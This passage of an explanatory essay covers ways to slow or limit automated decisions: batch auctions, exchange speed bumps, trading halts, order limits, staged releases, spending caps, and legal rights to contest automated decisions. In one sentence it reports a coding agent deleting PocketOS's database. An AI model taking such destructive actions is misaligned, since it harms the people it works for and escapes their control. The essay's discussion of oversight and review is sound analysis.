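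Speed still matters if the news comes just before an auction. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for the chance that the slower of two firms wins, where *L* is the time between auctions and *d* is how far the slower firm lags behind:

½ × (*L* − *d*) / *L*

If auctions run every two milliseconds and one firm is one millisecond slower than its rival, the slower firm wins only 25% of the time. *Libra* concludes that auctions need long intervals to make up for small differences in speed. But firms usually won races in London by 5 to 10 microseconds, and with a lag that small and 100 milliseconds between auctions, the slower firm's chance is above 49.99%. The formula behind these figures also assumes that two firms in the same auction are equally likely to win, whereas they would really compete on price.

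The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with similar Korean ones, leaving out the months around the switch, when the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting markets. After the switch, dealers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36.4%, while the rest of what dealers charge, which covers their other costs and profits, fell by 10.9%. The overall cost of trading rose by 5.1%, though in the least-traded third of the shares the two effects cancelled out.

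Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed trading firms, so it has an interest in the answer. It reports that, relative to Hong Kong, the quantity of shares on offer near the current price in Taiwan more than doubled, volatility fell by 18% and trading volume rose by 15%. The last two figures are too high. Volume grew by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel Securities subtracted one from the other to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.8 gives the correct relative increase, which is about 8%. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility to about 16%.

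Citadel Securities' finding that more shares were on offer is harder to dismiss. The firm counted offers at five price levels, while Indriawan and colleagues counted only those at the best price, where they found a slight fall. Continuous trading may therefore have helped investors with very large orders while making ordinary trades more expensive. Indriawan and colleagues' estimate of trading costs is more trustworthy because they measured those costs directly, whereas Citadel Securities inferred them from how much prices moved in two minutes.

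Five seconds is also fifty times as long as the interval that Budish and his co-authors had in mind, and longer intervals have their own drawbacks. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that Taiwan's market improved as the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5. Jagannathan (2022) calculated that holding auctions every second would produce nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while holding them every minute would make crashes much less severe.

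Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions, although some in Europe run them alongside continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that exchanges earn money from trading volume, which rose when Taiwan gave up its auctions, probably because of the speed races themselves.

### Delaying some orders

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. If it delays every order equally, the orders still arrive in the same sequence. IEX, a small American exchange, makes the delay useful by exempting itself. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling, describes how this works:

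1. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which adds 350 microseconds.
2. IEX's software receives prices from other exchanges without that delay.
3. If those prices suggest that a quote on IEX is about to become out of date, the software cancels or changes it, often before a rival's order has emerged from the coil.

The races on IEX's share market are concentrated in a very small part of the day. About 24% of trading took place when the software detected such a price move, which was 0.007% of the day, or less than two seconds in total.

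Eurex, a German exchange, chose a simpler design in 2019. It delayed orders for French share options by three milliseconds if they would trade immediately, but let dealers change or cancel their quotes without delay. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) found that the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowed by 15.9%. The gap that traders paid narrowed by only 0.6%, so most of the improvement was in quotes that nobody used. Fast traders became less active. Le Moign estimated that volume fell by 5.1%, but the AMF, the French market regulator, found no significant change.

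Prices also improved on Euronext, which offered many of the same options without a delay. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved there from Eurex may have increased competition. Or something else may have made French options cheaper to trade that year, in which case the delay explains less of the improvement on Eurex.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on its details. Le Moign cites research that found trading costs fell about 3% after IEX became a full exchange. The research also found higher costs at TSX Alpha in Canada, which delayed orders by a random one to three milliseconds and let traders pay to avoid the wait. Le Moign reports that in the laboratory experiment *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading* (2019), delaying some orders cut spending on speed by about 20%, while delaying everyone equally had no effect.

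Delays that apply only to some orders are controversial because they favour one side of a trade. A dealer protected by such a delay can withdraw an offer after an investor has tried to accept it. FIA (2019), a trade body for the futures industry, reported complaints that these delays would make it harder for customers to understand how an exchange handled their orders. When the SEC let IEX extend its system to options, Citadel Securities sued. Its lawyer told the court that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

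IEX replied that its software would interfere with quotes for less than 0.001% of the day on average. Citadel Securities wanted the SEC to count the affected orders instead of the time. That was reasonable, because a lot of trading can happen in a tiny part of the day, as it does on IEX's own share market. But ordinary investors cannot time their orders to those microseconds, so most of the affected orders probably come from firms trying to exploit out-of-date quotes.

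The court rejected all of Citadel Securities' objections on 29 May 2026. It had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that the delay will make options cheaper. Nobody had traded on the new market yet, so there were no results to examine.

### Stopping the market

A trading halt stops everyone at once. It gives people time to find out why prices are falling and lets buyers return, as they did after the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash. But a halt also prevents people who need to sell from selling, and those who expect a halt may sell early to avoid it.

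Suppose an investor needs cash today. Selling immediately in a falling market will probably cost $1 a share more than waiting, but being caught in a trading halt that lasts until tomorrow would cost $10 a share. The investor should therefore sell at once if the chance of a halt is above 10%. The sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the halt lasted only 15 minutes and being caught in it cost 50 cents a share, selling early would not be worthwhile even if a halt were certain.

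China introduced the more dangerous kind of halt on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would stop it for the rest of the day. Both halts took effect on 4 January and again on 7 January. On the second occasion, the market closed 29 minutes after it opened, with only about 14 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the scheme the next day.

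After the first halt, the index had to fall only another 2.1% to end the day's trading. The American system, by contrast, halts trading for 15 minutes at a 7% fall and again at 13%, so prices have to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second. Only a 20% fall ends the day's trading.

Researchers disagree about how much the magnet effect contributed to the failure of China's circuit breakers. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts increased volatility and delayed price adjustment. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Two days of halts are too few to settle this, because prices might have kept falling anyway.

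Theory gives some support to the critics. The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicts that prices become more volatile and trading increases as the market approaches a halt, and market data fit these predictions. A research review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that in most models, halts make prices less accurate, often by postponing a fall instead of preventing it. BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers* reports that academics mostly consider halts prudent but have little evidence that they reduce panic selling.

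Halting trading in some securities can also cause problems elsewhere in the market. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges automatically paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and dealers then struggled to price funds that held the paused shares. In August 2026, Taiwan's exchange shortened its cooling-off periods for individual shares after investors complained that they could not adjust their holdings during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

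### Stopping one firm

Limits on a single firm avoid most of these problems because the rest of the market keeps trading. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Their software must block orders that would put a customer or the firm itself over a preset financial limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight's limit failed to stop its orders because it was not connected to the firm's automated controls.

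The European Union has had similar rules since January 2018. Firms that trade by computer must limit the price, value and number of their orders, and their monitoring systems must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. They must also have a "kill switch" that immediately cancels all their outstanding orders. At Knight's rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about 800,000 dollars. If someone then took a minute to reach the kill switch, the firm would have lost another 10 million, so the alarm can't replace the automatic limits.

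A mistake at the American bank Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between blocking an order and warning about it. A trader in London meant to sell 58 million dollars of shares but entered an order for 444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked 255 billion of it. A pop-up listed hundreds of warnings about the rest, and the trader dismissed them without having to read them all. The remaining 189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the order after 1.4 billion, less than 1%, had been sold.

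Switching a system off can be harmful too. A dealer that cancels all its orders may be left with a large holding it was about to sell, and an automated car cannot safely stop in the fast lane. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how a system should stop safely.

### Limiting how far an error spreads

In a staged release, a company gives a new program to a few users first and waits before giving it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file of July 2024 to 1% of its customers' computers and waited ten minutes, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages. Staged releases make most customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

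The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has a 63% chance of finding it, and a trial on 3,000 has a 95% chance. The company also has to wait long enough for the fault to appear. Ten minutes is enough to reveal a crash, but a lender that tries a new model on 1% of its customers for a month will learn almost nothing about defaults. It would do better to cap the number of loans the model can approve until the first borrowers have had time to repay.

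A spending cap limits the damage from a fault even when nobody understands the cause. Suppose software pays an average of 20,000 dollars an hour in refunds, with a standard deviation of 4,000, and a fault adds 8,000 an hour. A lower cap would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

| Hourly cap | Unneeded stops when all is well | Average time to stop the fault | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
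| 28,000 dollars | One every 44 hours | 2 hours | 16,000 dollars |
| 32,000 dollars | One a month | 6 hours | 50,000 dollars |
| 36,000 dollars | One every 3.6 years | 44 hours | 350,000 dollars |

These figures hold if hourly refunds are normally distributed and independent of each other. A fault that paid out an extra million dollars an hour would hit any of the three caps in about two minutes. Caps therefore work well for stopping disasters but poorly for catching small, persistent errors, which regular sampling finds more cheaply.

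Designers can also make the easily reversed option the default. A storage company can keep deleted data for a week, which would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble when a coding agent deleted its database. A bank can hold a suspicious payment instead of approving or refusing it, much as the Mexican lender's overnight batches delayed its loans. In the earlier example, wrongly refusing a payment cost 20 dollars and approving a fraudulent one cost 500. Suppose holding an honest payment for a day costs 2 dollars, and a day is long enough to catch 80% of frauds. The bank should then approve payments with less than a 0.5% chance of fraud, refuse those above about 15%, and hold the rest. Without the option to hold, it would refuse every payment with more than a 3.8% chance of fraud, including many honest ones.

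### Giving people time to object

Caps protect whoever runs the system, but the people affected by a decision need to hear about it in time to challenge it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how far a further procedure would reduce that risk, and what the procedure would cost. This is close to the delay-error rule, with the government bearing the cost of delay.

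Notifying people helps only if the notice reaches them, and many of the people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud never saw its questions. If someone didn't reply, a safer system would try another way of reaching them or send the case to an employee.

An appeal works best if the decision does not take effect until the appeal ends. Otherwise, the delay harms the person who was wronged, and the agency has little reason to hurry. Suspending every decision would encourage hopeless appeals, though, so suspension makes most sense where losing the money would seriously harm the person and the agency could recover it later.

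Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

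Courts have blocked some obvious ways around this. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same year, a Dutch appeal court found that the human checks Uber made before dismissing drivers for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic.

Article 22 is weaker on timing, because an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can sometimes take two months more. Someone refused a credit card can probably wait that long, but a driver who has lost their only income may not be able to.

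Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. Providers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them safely. The Act also mentions the danger of trusting a machine too readily. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

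Neither law guarantees that the human reviewer will catch errors. If a company gave its reviewers a stop button but only 30 seconds per case, they would probably approve nearly everything. Regulators could get better evidence of whether review works by planting errors among the cases, as Anthropic did in its study of coding agents, and publishing how many the reviewers found.

### When rivals do not slow down

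Anyone who slows down alone may lose to a competitor who does not. For example, fast traders who disliked Eurex's delay could move to Euronext. IEX has offered investors protection from races since 2016 but still handles only about 3% of American share trading.

This objection does not hold when speed matters only in relation to rivals and everyone must follow the same rule, because nobody falls behind if everyone waits equally long. American law, for instance, gives most homeowners who refinance with a new lender three business days to cancel. The lender cannot pay out the money until those days have passed, so no lender can win customers by skipping the wait. A shared rule could also help online shoppers. In the earlier example of two shops, both prices would fall back to $4.00 if a regulator made the shops change their prices at the same time.

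A rule that imposes the same delay on all competitors needs an authority that can enforce it on every serious one. If one exchange must hold batch auctions and another need not, some of the races to trade first will move to the second exchange. A common delay also doesn't help when waiting itself causes harm. For example, making all stroke units wait an hour would treat the hospitals equally but seriously harm patients.

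Rival armies have no such authority over them. Governments can agree to keep a person in charge of certain weapons, but treaty inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can confirm that nobody has switched a weapon from manual to automatic. Where neither side can check the other, a government can still give itself more time to decide by acting on its own, for example by keeping some of its missiles on submarines.
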